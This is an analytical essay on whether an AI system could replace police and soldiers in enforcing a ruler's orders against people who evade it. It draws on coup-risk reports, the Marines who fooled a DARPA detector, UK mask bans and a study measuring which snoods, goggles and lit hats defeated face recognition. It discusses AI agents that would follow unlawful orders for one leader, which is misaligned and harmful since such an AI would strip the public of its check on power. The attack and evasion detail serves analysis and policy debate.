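# How well AI enforcement must withstand a population that evades it

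## What an AI enforcer is and why resistance changes the test

An AI enforcer is an AI system that finds, identifies, tracks, punishes or physically stops people who break a ruler's orders, with few or no humans involved. Police already use parts of one, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with police records, but a complete one remains hypothetical. It matters politically because a ruler who had one would no longer need police officers and soldiers to agree to carry out orders. It is hard to judge whether it could do their work, because ordinary accuracy figures are based on people who are not trying to evade the camera. People who resist a government cover their faces, wear patterned clothing, jam drones, put out decoys, smash equipment and feed false reports into databases.

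### Why rulers have needed people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could end rulers' need for human cooperation. They note that even dictators rely on soldiers for force, civil servants for administration, and a workforce for everything else. That reliance spreads power through a society, and people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has limited what rulers can do. Advanced AI would let a leader replace those people with systems loyal to one person. Strikes and civil disobedience might then stop working, since the ruler could replace the strikers.

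Davidson gives an example of rulers' dependence on society's cooperation in Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. After a military coup in Ghana, dissatisfaction was so widespread that the country returned to a more democratic government. Soldiers come from the society they are supposed to control, and the new rulers needed the rest of that society to cooperate. Davidson thinks they might not have needed that cooperation if they had had powerful enough AI.

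Legal writers reach a similar conclusion by considering punishment. An article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, uses the term "AI henchmen" for government AI agents that would break the law for their principal. A human subordinate who receives a criminal order has to consider the risk of prison, whereas an AI agent has no innate fear of punishment and can't be meaningfully punished. The law article *Law-Following AI* similarly warns that government AI agents not designed to obey the law may follow unlawful orders much more readily than human employees would.

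*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) counters that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. Software agents lack the psychology that makes people loyal or afraid, so an autonomous agent could also act against the regime that deployed it. This is a serious objection to the claim that the machines would obey, but it does not address the argument's other premise, that obedient machines could do the job.

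Forethought mostly assumes that second claim. Its report concerns AI that surpasses top human experts and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Forethought puts the capabilities needed far beyond those of systems in April 2025, but notes that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI of that kind plausible within five or ten years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) briefly describes a dictator who builds an automated army and police force of drones and robots to suppress uprisings. Suppressing an uprising is a much larger job than seizing power. Davidson tells Filan that a loyal tenth of an automated military might be enough for a coup if the other nine tenths did nothing by default. After the coup, a population that rejects the new ruler can keep resisting and changing its tactics.

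### A banned gathering, step by step

In March 2025 the Hungarian parliament banned Pride events, set fines for attending them and proposed using facial recognition to identify participants, according to Context (2025), a Thomson Reuters Foundation news site. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* reports that the amendments extended facial recognition to minor infractions and peaceful assemblies. Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged* reports that participants risk fines of up to 500 euros and organisers up to a year in prison, and that the banned Budapest march still became the country's biggest anti-government demonstration in years.

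Suppose a ruler wanted to enforce such a ban without any officers. Cameras on poles, vehicles or drones would have to cover the square (sensing). Software would have to find each person in the images (detecting), follow them from one camera to the next (tracking) and name them by comparing their face with a database (identifying). It would then have to determine whether the person had joined the march or was a journalist, a resident or somebody waiting for a bus (deciding). Finally, the system would have to issue a fine or send a machine to block or seize the person (acting). These steps form the enforcement chain, and a failure at any of them can let a person go free.

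Whether an AI enforcer works against protesters depends on what the ruler wants done to them, because a failure that blocks one order may not affect another. Fining protesters requires identifying them, so a mask that defeats identification also prevents the fine. But the enforcer can clear a square without identifying anyone, and a masked crowd is about as easy to detect as an unmasked one.

The definition of an AI enforcer also depends on whether a human must approve its actions. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke with Military Times said it leaves the final strike decision to a human operator. A ruler with such drones still depends on the operators. A ruler also depends on police officers if they must confirm each face match before anyone receives a fine, though the force might need far fewer officers than before.

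Losses compound from one step to the next. If sensing, detecting, tracking, identifying and deciding each work for 90% of the people present, and the failures are unrelated, all five work for 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%. Developers usually publish the score for one component, which can be high even when the whole system misses about two marchers in five.

### How a detector and a recogniser reach an answer

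A person detector is a neural network, a program with millions of internal numbers that engineers adjust until its outputs match the labels on a set of example pictures. In common designs, the network proposes many boxes of different sizes at different places in an image, and scores each from 0 to 1 by how closely its contents resemble the people in the training pictures. Software then discards every box that scores below a threshold, say 0.5. Where several of the remaining boxes overlap heavily, it keeps the one with the highest score, on the assumption that they all surround the same person.

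A marcher whose best box scores 0.45 drops out at this point, and later stages receive no trace of them. A person can therefore escape while still visible by looking different enough from the training pictures.

A face recogniser then finds the face in the picture and turns it into a list of numbers, called a template or faceprint. In current systems, a neural network produces a few hundred numbers that have no simple meaning individually. Engineers train the network so that two photographs of the same person give nearby lists and photographs of different people give distant ones. The New Indian Express' *When the state never forgets* describes the numbers as measurements of landmarks, such as the distance between the eyes or the contour of the jaw, which is a fair description of early systems but not of current ones.

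The software then compares the two lists, a and b, as arrows in a space with a few hundred dimensions. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as the angle grows. If the score reaches the threshold, the software reports a match. At a demonstration, it compares each passer-by with every template on a watchlist, the set of known faces that the police have loaded.

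Delhi Police deployed live facial recognition from command vehicles at a youth-led protest in 2026. They had earlier treated any match above 80% similarity as a positive identification, according to disclosures that digital rights groups obtained. The 80% is a similarity score, not the probability that the police have the right person, which also depends on how many people on the watchlist are in the crowd.

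A system can miss a person it should have flagged, or raise a false alarm about someone it should have left alone. Raising the threshold for a flag reduces false alarms but increases misses. In an invented example, a crowd of 50,000 includes 500 wanted people, and the system misses 10% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It produces 450 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so 90% of its alarms are correct. If half of the wanted people hide their faces well enough to escape detection, the correct alarms fall to 225 while the false ones stay at about 50, and the share of correct alarms drops to 82%. The system now catches fewer than half of the wanted people, although its performance on uncovered faces has not changed. If false alarms and real violations together exceed what the system can act on, it becomes saturated, and even correct alarms can go unanswered.

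### Clean and robust performance

Clean performance is how often a system is right when nobody is trying to defeat it. Robust performance is how often it is right when people are trying, under stated limits on what they know and can spend. For a system that uses a camera, let x be the picture of a person who does nothing special, y the right answer, and S the set of pictures the same person could produce with the disguises available to them. Clean performance is then the probability that the system returns y for x, and robust performance is the probability that it returns y for every picture in S.

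The word "every" sets a strict standard, because the system has to survive the best disguise available to that person. An average would let successes against poor disguises offset failures against good ones. Doing nothing is always one of the options, so robust performance can never exceed clean performance. The figure is meaningless without S, because seventy per cent against sunglasses is a different result from seventy per cent against a full mask. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the system fails, likewise means little unless the tester states what counted as an attempt and as a failure.

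Resistance also makes adding cameras less effective, though this works well against ordinary error. If each camera misses a person half the time because of light and angle, and the person passes five cameras with unrelated errors, at least one will catch the person 97% of the time. But someone who wears a mask past all five cameras makes the misses related, so the extra cameras help much less than the calculation suggests.

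The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes two types of attack by when they happen. In evasion, the attacker changes the input to a working model so that it gives the wrong answer. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data or the model itself. NIST's examples of evasion include stop signs that a vision system mistook for speed limit signs and people whom a system misidentified because of the glasses they wore. NIST's classification excludes ordinary inaccuracy and conventional hacking of the computers that run a model.

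"Evasion" and "poisoning" both need a slightly wider sense for enforcement. NIST's evasion attacks produce inputs that people often cannot tell from the originals, but a protester has no reason to be subtle if no human is watching. Evasion here therefore includes wearing a scarf or an adversarial pattern, which is a print computed to make a particular kind of model fail. Poisoning also includes corrupting any data the enforcer relies on after training, such as its watchlist and reports from informers.

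How much harm an attacker can do depends partly on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its internal numbers, and can compute which change to the picture lowers the score fastest. An attacker with partial knowledge may know the type of model or own a similar one. An attacker with no knowledge can only try changes and watch the results, or prepare an attack on another model and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Most citizens would start with little or no knowledge, but a single leaked model or captured drone can raise everyone's knowledge at once.

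Modern cryptography often relies on algorithms that can be formally proved secure under certain conditions, but NIST notes that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs. Most defences for machine-learning systems are used because they appear to work. A claim that a system is robust therefore rests on tests, and its reliability depends on how hard the testers tried to break the system.

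### Conditions that differ, and people who make them differ

Systems that do well in a laboratory often do badly outside it. This can be because the world simply differs from the training data, or because an opponent is working to make it differ. People tend to confuse these two causes.

A US Air Force example from 2021 belongs to the first kind. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer on the air staff, about an experimental target-recognition program. The program first received data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an angle. When it then received data from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". Nobody had hidden the missiles, and Simpson blamed the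 training data.

The 90% in the headline was the program's confidence in its answers when three in four of them were wrong, not its accuracy before the conditions changed. Defense One reports that the program performed well in the good condition but gives no figure, so the size of the drop is unknown. Military Times later wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", which overstates the Defense One story it draws on, where Simpson described a test with a change of sensor and viewing angle. Both accounts rely on one general's spoken remarks, so the second does not confirm the first.

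Even so, the detail about confidence matters for an AI enforcer. A common safeguard lets the machine act alone when its confidence is high and refers other cases to a person. This safeguard would have let the machine act on the wrong answers without human review.

A better-known example of the second kind of failure comes from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a robot to detect people approaching a squad. According to Task & Purpose's retelling, *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, Marines spent six days walking around in front of the robot to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot and touch it without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two more crept up under a cardboard box, and Phil Root, the DARPA official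 who told Scharre the story, remembered hearing them giggle the whole way. Another stripped a fir tree and carried it in front of him. WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023), which draws on the same book, gives the distance in yards.

The Marines fooled the model without needing its internal numbers. They knew roughly what its training data contained, because Marines had supplied it by walking, so they avoided walking. A human sentry would have easily noticed a giggling box. For replacing guards, this matters more than the score, because the disguises exploited a weakness that human guards do not have. A thousand robots may also all run one model, unlike human sentries, who differ from one another. A trick that works on one robot would then work on the rest until somebody retrained them. Forethought raises a related worry that hackers might need only a few common vulnerabilities to compromise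 most of an automated army.

This story shows that the failure was possible, and that ordinary ingenuity on a single day was enough to cause it. If the eight failures had been independent attempts, we could say with 95% confidence that the robot's true chance of catching such an intruder was below about 31%. But two pairs worked together, so there were at most six independent attempts, and the upper limit rises to about 39%. Both figures are rough and apply only to that detector, trained on six days of pictures of people walking.

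The story also lacks a control. Neither retelling includes how often the robot detected Marines who walked up to it normally on the seventh day, and a detector that had stopped working would have produced the same score. People also repeat such stories because they are funny, and a test in which the robot caught all eight Marines would probably not have made it into a book. Scharre himself told Task & Purpose that the result does not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and the field has advanced a lot since then.

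Engineers could have added somersaults and boxes to the training data the following week, but the Marines could then have thought of something else. A serious test therefore has to let the opponent respond to each fix. Scharre's point that the military works against adversaries, and that "people will always have the ability to evolve", would hold even with a better detector.

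## Describing the population the system will face

The Marines who reached the robot had one day, almost no equipment, and nothing to fear if it caught them. People living under a ruler may have some money and years to prepare, and may go to prison if a disguise fails. A tester therefore has to describe the opponent before measuring anything, because the description determines which disguises belong in the set S.

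Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, criticised much of their own field for skipping this step. They examined more than fifty papers on protecting machine-learning models from attack, nearly all of which assumed an opponent who receives a random input, such as a picture, and may alter it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product or system whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible.

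### The cheapest route

Real attackers tend to use whatever works for the least effort. Researchers often use the example of someone who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier, takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works. A driver who wants to avoid traffic fines would likewise rather hide the number plate than compute a pattern that makes the software misread it, since a misread plate only guarantees that a human will look at the photograph.

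Their reasoning also applies to a protester in a mask, though none of their examples is one. Someone who wants to evade a face recogniser could wear glasses with a pattern computed to fool it, or pull up a scarf. The scarf costs almost nothing and requires no knowledge of the software. It won't always work, because some recognisers can match a partly covered face, but most people would try it first.

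Whether people can use the easiest disguises depends on whether human guards are also watching. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a group of banned people trying to get any one member past cameras that check faces against a watchlist. Guards at the entrances don't know the banned faces, but they make sure that everyone who enters has a visible face, so an intruder has to look like an ordinary person with a mostly bare face and can't wear a mask. Without the guards, intruders can wear anything. A ruler who replaces the guards with software to stop depending on them therefore lets people use the easiest disguises again. Gilmer and colleagues present these scenarios as sketches and give no data on how crowds behave.

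### What to write down

A description of the population should begin with what people want. A marcher who wants to avoid a fine succeeds if the software makes any error that keeps it from identifying them. Passing for a specific other person is much harder. Someone who only wants to occupy a public square may not need to fool the software at all.

The description should also estimate how many people are present, how many of them the enforcer wants, and how many will try to evade it. If a share e of the people evade, the system is right (1 − e) × C + e × R of the time, where C is its clean performance and R its robust performance. Making a model more robust often lowers C, so whether it is worthwhile depends on e. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a hardened image classifier beat an ordinary one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, and only for the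 attack tested.

Knowing the system means knowing who is on the watchlist as well as how the model works. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026) explains that English police generally build their watchlists from custody photographs of wanted people, so a dissident they have never arrested may have no reason to hide from those cameras. If a ruler loaded every passport photograph, many more people would have a reason to cover their faces.

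Feedback determines how quickly people can improve on that knowledge. Gilmer and colleagues drew lines at random angles across pictures of handwritten digits and needed a median of six tries to fool a model that had resisted many attacks of the kind its designers expected. Digits are a much simpler problem than faces, and the researchers could fail without risking arrest, whereas a protester who tests a disguise on a police camera may get only one attempt. Feedback also depends on how the enforcer responds. A machine that stops people on the spot shows everyone nearby which disguises fail, while a fine that arrives three weeks later reveals much less.

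A description of the population should include its access to AI models as well as its money and skill, which limit what people can make or buy. AI models can partly substitute for skill. A person with face-recognition software on a laptop can compare disguises in private, and a general-purpose assistant can explain how recognisers work. How much this helps against a police system that outsiders have never seen depends on whether methods that fool the available models also fool that system. Information about access to AI models will go out of date sooner than the rest of the description, and a ruler who controls which models people can reach can change that access.

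Coordination can matter more than any individual's skill. If a checkpoint has a 90% chance of catching each intruder, and the attempts are independent, a group of ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one person through. Group members can also share what worked and dress alike.

Finally, the tester needs the penalty for being caught evading, which is separate from the penalty for whatever the person was trying to hide.

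### Three populations

These entries differ greatly between a lone dissident, an organised movement and a large public that simply stops complying. The table gives plausible entries for each, but they are judgements that a real assessment would replace with local facts.

| | Lone dissident | Organised movement | Public that stops complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Avoid a match, perhaps for years | Act together and go home unidentified | Carry on as before without a fine |
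| Numbers | One | Hundreds to tens of thousands | Hundreds of thousands or more |
| Knowledge of the system | News reports | Pooled observations, perhaps a leak or a captured device | Rumour |
| Money and skill | Little money, skill varies | Some funds and a few specialists | Very little per person |
| Feedback | Rare, and one failure may be the last | Steady, as members compare results | Plentiful, since people see whether their neighbours get fined |
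| Coordination | None | Agreed clothing, times and routes | Imitation |
| Access to AI models | Whatever a private person can reach | The same, with members who can use it well | The same, mostly unused |
| Penalty for evading | Severe, on one person | Varies, and members may share the cost | Small per person, hard to impose on all |
| Likeliest method | Looking ordinary | Masks and matching clothes | None |

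Two English protests in September 2026 fit the middle column. Eastern Eye's *Shabana Mahmood tells police to crack down on far-right, anti-migrant protests* (2026) describes hundreds of people in black clothes and face masks who blocked roads in Dover one day and gathered in Portsmouth the next. The crowds surprised police, who made no arrests at either protest, and evidence emerged that the organisers were determined to avoid detection. This doesn't show that masks stopped the police from responding, because Kent's force later admitted that it had not acted on warning calls it received the evening before.

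The banned Pride march in Budapest comes closer to the last column. Participants had little need for disguise because so many others were committing the same offence, and an enforcer would have struggled to act on all the names it collected. The same person can also move between columns. A dissident who avoids cameras all year may join a crowd of thousands for an afternoon, so a test against lone evaders can't establish how well a system will work during a march.

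### When a mask gives its wearer away

A ruler without guards could have the software flag every covered face, but this works only sometimes. In *Masking protest*, Fraser Sampson, a former UK biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, writes that the only person in the street in a balaclava may attract investigation, but the same isn't true of hundreds of people in matching dark clothes.

Suppose a crowd of 10,000 people includes 100 whom the enforcer wants, and 80 of those 100 wear masks. If 2% of the other 9,900 people also wear masks, perhaps because they have a cold, that adds 198, for a total of 278 masked people. Of these, 80, or 29%, are wanted. Stopping everyone in a mask would be much more efficient than stopping people at random, since only 1% of the crowd is wanted.

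Now suppose 60% of the others wear masks. That adds 5,940 masked faces, so the 80 wanted people make up only 1.3% of the 6,020 total, and a mask is almost worthless as a clue. In general, if a share s of the crowd is wanted, a share m of the wanted people wear masks, and a share w of the others do, the share of masked people who are wanted is ms / (ms + w(1 − s)). When w equals m, this reduces to s, and a mask gives no information about who is wanted.

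Most of the dilution happens when only a small share of the people who aren't wanted cover their faces. If 7% of them do, only about 10% of masked people are wanted, so a modest number of sympathisers, or cold weather, can protect the people who need to hide.

The 29% also depends on how common wanted people are. If only 10 of the 10,000 were wanted and 8 of them wore masks, about 4% of masked people would be wanted, even if few other people wore masks. Ordinary streets may be closer to this case. Essex police scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests, according to The Guardian's figures in Statewatch, or about one arrest for every 19,000 faces. Arrests undercount the wanted people who walked past, but probably not by enough for 1 in 100 passersby to have been wanted.

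Whether people wear masks depends on what a mask saves them and what it risks. Suppose an unmasked marcher has a 60% chance of a 500-euro fine and a masked one has a 10% chance, so a mask saves 250 euros on average. If wearing a mask carries its own fine of 1,000 euros, it is worth wearing only while the chance of that fine is below 25%. If the enforcer can stop 100 masked people in a day, the chance falls below 25% only when more than 400 people wear masks. People don't decide by arithmetic alone, but this suggests why a crowd may go suddenly from almost no masks to almost all masks, and why a tester can't treat the share of evaders as fixed.

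### Banning the mask

Governments have tried to change the calculation by banning masks. Law-abiding people then uncover their faces, so the remaining masks become suspicious again. A ban also makes wearing a mask an offence, so police can act without knowing who the wearer is.

In October 2019, after four months of protests, Hong Kong's government used a colonial-era emergency law to ban face coverings at public meetings, marches and unlawful assemblies, with penalties of up to a year in prison and a fine of HK$25,000. Police could also order anyone in a public place to uncover their face. Thousands of people marched in masks that weekend anyway. Many of the most active protesters already risked up to ten years in prison for rioting, so another year for wearing a mask may have mattered less to them than the mask's help in avoiding a riot charge. A court struck down the ban in November, but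 the Court of Final Appeal upheld it in December 2020, by which time the government had made masks compulsory in public because of the pandemic.

Police in England and Wales have long been able to order people to remove face coverings in areas that a senior officer has designated, under section 60AA of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994. The government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a loophole that let protesters take off a mask when ordered, walk to another area and put it back on. Since 29 June 2026, concealing one's identity inside a designated protest area has itself been an offence, punishable by up to a month in prison, a £1,000 fine, or both.

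An inspector can designate an area if they reasonably believe that a protest may take place there, that it is likely to involve offences, and that the designation would help to prevent them. *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), by the civil liberties group Liberty, gives the maximum period as 24 hours, as does Byline Times' *Masks, Flares and Climbing Statues* (2026), which relies on a Home Office circular. The government's factsheet gives 48 hours. The offence exempts people who cover their faces for health, religious or work reasons. Liberty objects that the exemption helps only after an arrest, so police could arrest a woman in a niqab and leave her to prove her reason later.

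Police used the new power in Portsmouth on 12 September, the weekend after the masked crowds. *Police to use new powers banning face coverings at Portsmouth protests*, from the local news site UKNIP, reports that the ban covered a large part of the city for 24 hours and applied to both anti-immigration and anti-racism protesters. Hits Radio's *Portsmouth protests appear to pass peacefully* reports that nobody wore a mask at either gathering, but LBC's *Man, 76, charged with concealing identity after 'wearing a burkha'* reports at least one exception.

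The man denies the charge. LBC's *'I am studying Islam'* reports that he claims a religious exemption and told the court he had shown himself to every camera, including the drones overhead. The judge began by asking him to uncover his face so the court could identify him, and set a trial for 16 February. A single covered face was easy to pick out in a bare-faced crowd, as the calculation predicts.

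Portsmouth is better evidence for the ban than Hong Kong, but it covers only one afternoon. The march was planned and kept to agreed places, whereas the earlier crowd had gathered after a dinghy arrived, and the people keenest to hide may have stayed at home. Peaceful marchers also had much less to gain from a mask than Hong Kong's protesters did. The ban worked with hundreds of officers in the city, who had warned that they would arrest anyone who covered up. An AI enforcer that only watches and sends fines can't arrest anyone. It would need something on the ground that can physically stop people, or a way to recognise them without seeing their faces.

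British police make a similar point about their own cameras. David Kennedy, general secretary of the Scottish Police Federation, saw "little point" in spending millions on facial recognition if a criminal can put on a mask, according to Scottish Legal News' *Police call for powers to remove face coverings*. Sampson also expects police facial recognition to have a very limited effect unless the police can require people to show their faces. He notes reports that 68% of the British public support such powers.

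Opponents argue that most people who cover their faces at protests have reasons that a government shouldn't punish. The campaign group Big Brother Watch cites the risks of job loss, press attacks, social exclusion and unwarranted police intelligence-gathering. Liberty adds the risks of infection and of strangers publishing a protester's personal details online. *Legislating against concealing identity at protests* (Whetton, 2025), written while Parliament was still considering the bill, examines the bill's potential conflicts with the rights to expression and assembly in the European Convention on Human Rights. These objections also affect the calculation, because the more people cover up for innocent reasons, the weaker a mask is as evidence of bad intent and the more innocent people a ban exposes to arrest.

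### Live facial recognition at British protests

London's Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition at a protest for the first time on 16 May 2026, during an anti-immigration march called Unite the Kingdom. The cameras supplemented the human force. Police Professional's *MPS to deploy facial recognition at protests for first time* (2026) reported plans for about 4,000 officers in central London that day, along with drones, helicopters, horses and dogs, to police two major demonstrations and the FA Cup Final.

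In Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition technology used at London protest for the first time* (2026), Jasleen Chaggar, the group's legal and policy officer, warned that Britain risked becoming "a nation of suspects". Eastern Eye reported that after the masked protests in September, the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told senior officers to make full use of their powers, including mask bans and facial recognition. She argued that crowds in black with balaclavas communicated "obvious malign intent" and frightened residents. Andy Mariner, who leads on public order for the National Police Chiefs' Council, replied that commanders were ready to use every power where proportionate and necessary. Chaggar said the combination of mask bans, facial recognition and number-plate cameras threatened lawful expression, and warned that a government could use it against any cause.

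The two sides also disagree about how well the cameras work. The Met credits facial recognition with more than 2,000 arrests since the start of 2024, according to LBC's *Thousands of Oxford Street Christmas shoppers could have faces scanned* (2026). Critics compare arrests with the number of people scanned. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* reports that Hampshire's force scanned 406,001 faces over a year and recorded 26 arrests, which Chaggar called completely disproportionate. Both results come from ordinary streets, where few people were trying to hide, and neither measures how many wanted people passed the cameras unnoticed.

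*On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (The Star, 2026) reports a defender's claim that no arrest has ever followed a false alert. That claim leaves out stops that don't end in arrest, and arrests based on other kinds of facial recognition. Biometric Update reports that in February 2024 the Met's system misidentified Shaun Thompson as his brother, and officers stopped him and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. In January 2026, police held Alvi Choudhury, a Southampton software engineer, for nearly ten hours after a search of stored images wrongly linked him to a burglary. The search used a different technology from the live cameras, and officers had looked at the match themselves before the arrest.

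Thompson and Big Brother Watch's director challenged the Met's policy in the High Court, which dismissed their case on 21 April 2026 and found that the revised policy sufficiently limited the technology's use. Members of the House of Lords were still unhappy in July, when Lord Foster, who chairs the justice committee, asked Mahmood why police had extended the technology to fixed cameras without a proper legal basis. She replied that a basis already existed but that forces needed a clearer framework (Biometric Update, *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*, 2026).

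The government promised that framework on 4 November. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) sets out plans for a specific law, a code of practice and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. Big Brother Watch objects that the safeguards come after police have spread the technology, and that the cameras treat everyone who passes as a suspect. The announcement sets no separate rule for protests. Police would be able to use the cameras when they believe wanted people could be in an area, and they could reasonably believe that of almost any large march.

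## Measuring masks, makeup and other face disguises

Researchers can't tell from police arrest figures how well facial recognition works on covered faces, so they put disguises on volunteers and count how often the software still identifies them.

A disguise can defeat the software by keeping the face detector from finding a face, or by changing the template of a detected face so that it no longer matches the stored photograph. In the second case, the system reports no match or, if someone else's template is close to the altered one, names the wrong person.

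When the software finds no face, the ruler loses one fine, but when it returns the wrong name, the ruler fines a person who may have stayed at home, and nothing in the output marks the error.

A fair test of a disguise needs to film people walking, because their faces turn, blur and pass through bad light, but the camera also captures many frames that could produce a match. It needs several recognition models, since a disguise that defeats one may not affect another. The stored faces should number in the thousands, as they do on a police watchlist. The same people must also walk past the same camera with bare faces, a control missing from the story of the Marines and the cardboard box.

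### Thirty-nine people at a gate

*Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2026) came closer to these conditions than most earlier work, which usually altered photographs on a computer. The researchers started from what someone with no computing knowledge might try. Six product designers came up with 120 ideas in a two-hour workshop. The researchers tried 50 of them on themselves in 2021, and 19 defeated every combination of camera and model they had. Most of the makeup failed, and so did masks that covered only the mouth and chin. The researchers inferred that the software relied mainly on the eyes and the bridge of the nose.

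The researchers turned the successful ideas into seven disguises. Three were snoods, thin fabric tubes that cover the face, printed with lines, blobs or crosses. The others were dusty safety goggles, glasses with lights, and two hats that shone white or coloured light on the face. Volunteers wore the three lit devices both on and off, giving ten disguise conditions. The researchers chose comfortable versions of the lit devices over the more effective ones from their laboratory, and later called this a mistake.

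In a pilot, 14 white volunteers walked through a hall with a camera high in one corner, along a corridor with patchy light, and up to a gate with a camera at face height, as at passport control. At the gate, both models tested identified every bare-faced walker. In the hall and the corridor, one model's accuracy was 70% or lower even on bare faces, and the other's was that low for nearly every disguise. The main study used only the gate, where the software does best. A camera above a public square is more like the one in the hall, so the figures below probably overstate how well any system would identify people at a march.

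The main study had 39 participants: 22 white people, 9 Indians and 8 Nigerians. The database held one good frontal photograph of each participant. The researchers took two frames per second from each video, ran every frame through the software, and labelled the video with the name that came up most often. They did this with 54 configurations, each a combination of a face detector, a recognition model and a formula for the distance between two templates. In January 2024 they ran the same videos through three newer models.

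The table shows the percentage of the 22 white participants whom the software named correctly in tests by Petrelli and colleagues. The first two columns of figures give results for the best configuration for each disguise in each year. The last two give results for a single configuration built on QMagFace, one of the newer models, first with the original 39 faces in the database and then with 3,000 more.

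| Disguise | Best of 2023 | Best of 2024 | QMagFace, 39 faces | QMagFace, 3,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Snood with lines | 18 | 76 | 62 | 20 |
| Snood with blobs | 33 | 90 | 71 | 30 |
| Snood with crosses | 48 | 95 | 95 | 68 |
| Dusty goggles | 40 | 68 | 50 | 24 |
| White-light hat, on | 55 | 45 | 32 | 24 |
| White-light hat, off | 82 | 91 | 86 | 90 |
| Coloured-light hat, on | 68 | 76 | 57 | 65 |
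| Coloured-light hat, off | 64 | 100 | 76 | 85 |
| Glasses, lit | 59 | 73 | 55 | 57 |
| Glasses, unlit | 73 | 86 | 82 | 81 |

### What a year of new models changed

The snood with lines was the most effective disguise against the 2023 software, which identified 18% of the people wearing it. A year later, the best configuration identified 76%. For the snood with blobs, the rate rose from 33% to 90%.

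Most of that gain came from finding more faces. In all the videos of white participants in the lined snood, the best 2023 configuration found 42 faces and the best 2024 configuration found 361. For the snood with blobs, the 2023 total was six. Six faces are too few for the software to have correctly named a third of the 22 people, so the percentages must leave out videos in which it found no face. At most two of the 22 (9%) can have been named correctly in that snood. The 2023 scores therefore overstate how well the old software did, and the true improvement was larger than the table shows.

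With the new models, the best score for white participants wearing the white-light hat fell from 55% to 45%, which made the hat the most effective disguise of 2024. QMagFace's developers designed it to cope with poor pictures and partly hidden faces, and it seems to need only a few visible features. Petrelli and colleagues think the bright light washes out the nose and the outline of the face on pale skin, so it may remove the features that such a model uses.

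In 2024 the researchers ran newer software on the videos they already had of the volunteers, and a ruler who keeps footage of a march could do the same. A disguise that defeats today's software may therefore fail when next year's is run on the same footage. The comparison favours the system in one respect, because the disguises stayed the same while the software improved, and real protesters could have changed theirs too.

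### Picking the winner afterwards

The researchers ran every configuration on every disguise, and the columns headed "best" give the highest scores. A police force can't choose by results in this way, because it has to pick one configuration before a march, without knowing who will come or what they will wear. Petrelli and colleagues say this too, and add that quite a few configurations scored zero against the snoods.

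Picking the best configuration after testing also favours lucky ones. Suppose ten configurations each recognise half of all people in a certain disguise, and researchers test them on eight volunteers. Each has about a 14% chance of recognising six or more. If their errors are unrelated, there is a 79% chance that at least one will, and the researchers would then report a best result of 75% or higher for software whose true rate is 50%. Real configurations share many errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

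Recognition rates varied widely with the configuration. For white participants in the lined snood, the best 2024 result was 76%, while the fixed configuration, QMagFace with a different distance formula, scored 62% on the same videos. The gap was larger for the eight Nigerian participants in that snood. One of the newer configurations recognised 62% of them, and the fixed configuration recognised none.

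The groups are also very small. One person changes the score by 12.5 percentage points among the Nigerian participants and 11 among the Indian participants. A perfect score on eight people is compatible with a true rate as low as 63%. Even among the white participants, 76% is about 16 people, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 92%. Some of the paper's conclusions about skin colour depend on a single person. Petrelli and colleagues write that light from the hats made black participants easier to recognise, but in 2023 the best configuration identified 75% of them with the white-light hat on and 88% with it off, a difference of one person in the opposite direction.

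The evidence of improvement between the two years is stronger. The line, blob and cross snoods all gained more than 40 points among white participants, and the pattern was similar among Indian participants.

### Adding 3,000 strangers

In the main study, the software only had to tell 39 people apart. Petrelli and colleagues then added 3,000 faces from Labelled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of news photographs, and repeated the test with the fixed QMagFace configuration. Bare-faced white participants were almost as easy to recognise as before, at 95%. The recognition rate for the lined snood fell from 62% to 20%, and the rates for the blob snood and the goggles also fell by more than half.

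Adding strangers to a database reduces face recognition accuracy more for disguised faces than for bare ones, because a disguised face is harder to distinguish from other people's. Let q be the chance that a random stranger's photograph matches a person's face better than their own photograph does. If the database contains N strangers and we treat them as independent, the software ranks the right person first with probability (1 − q)^N. If q is 1 in 2,000 for a disguised face, the software is right 98% of the time with 38 strangers in the database and 22% of the time with 3,038. If q is 1 in 100,000 for a bare face, the software is still right 97% of the time with 3,038 strangers.

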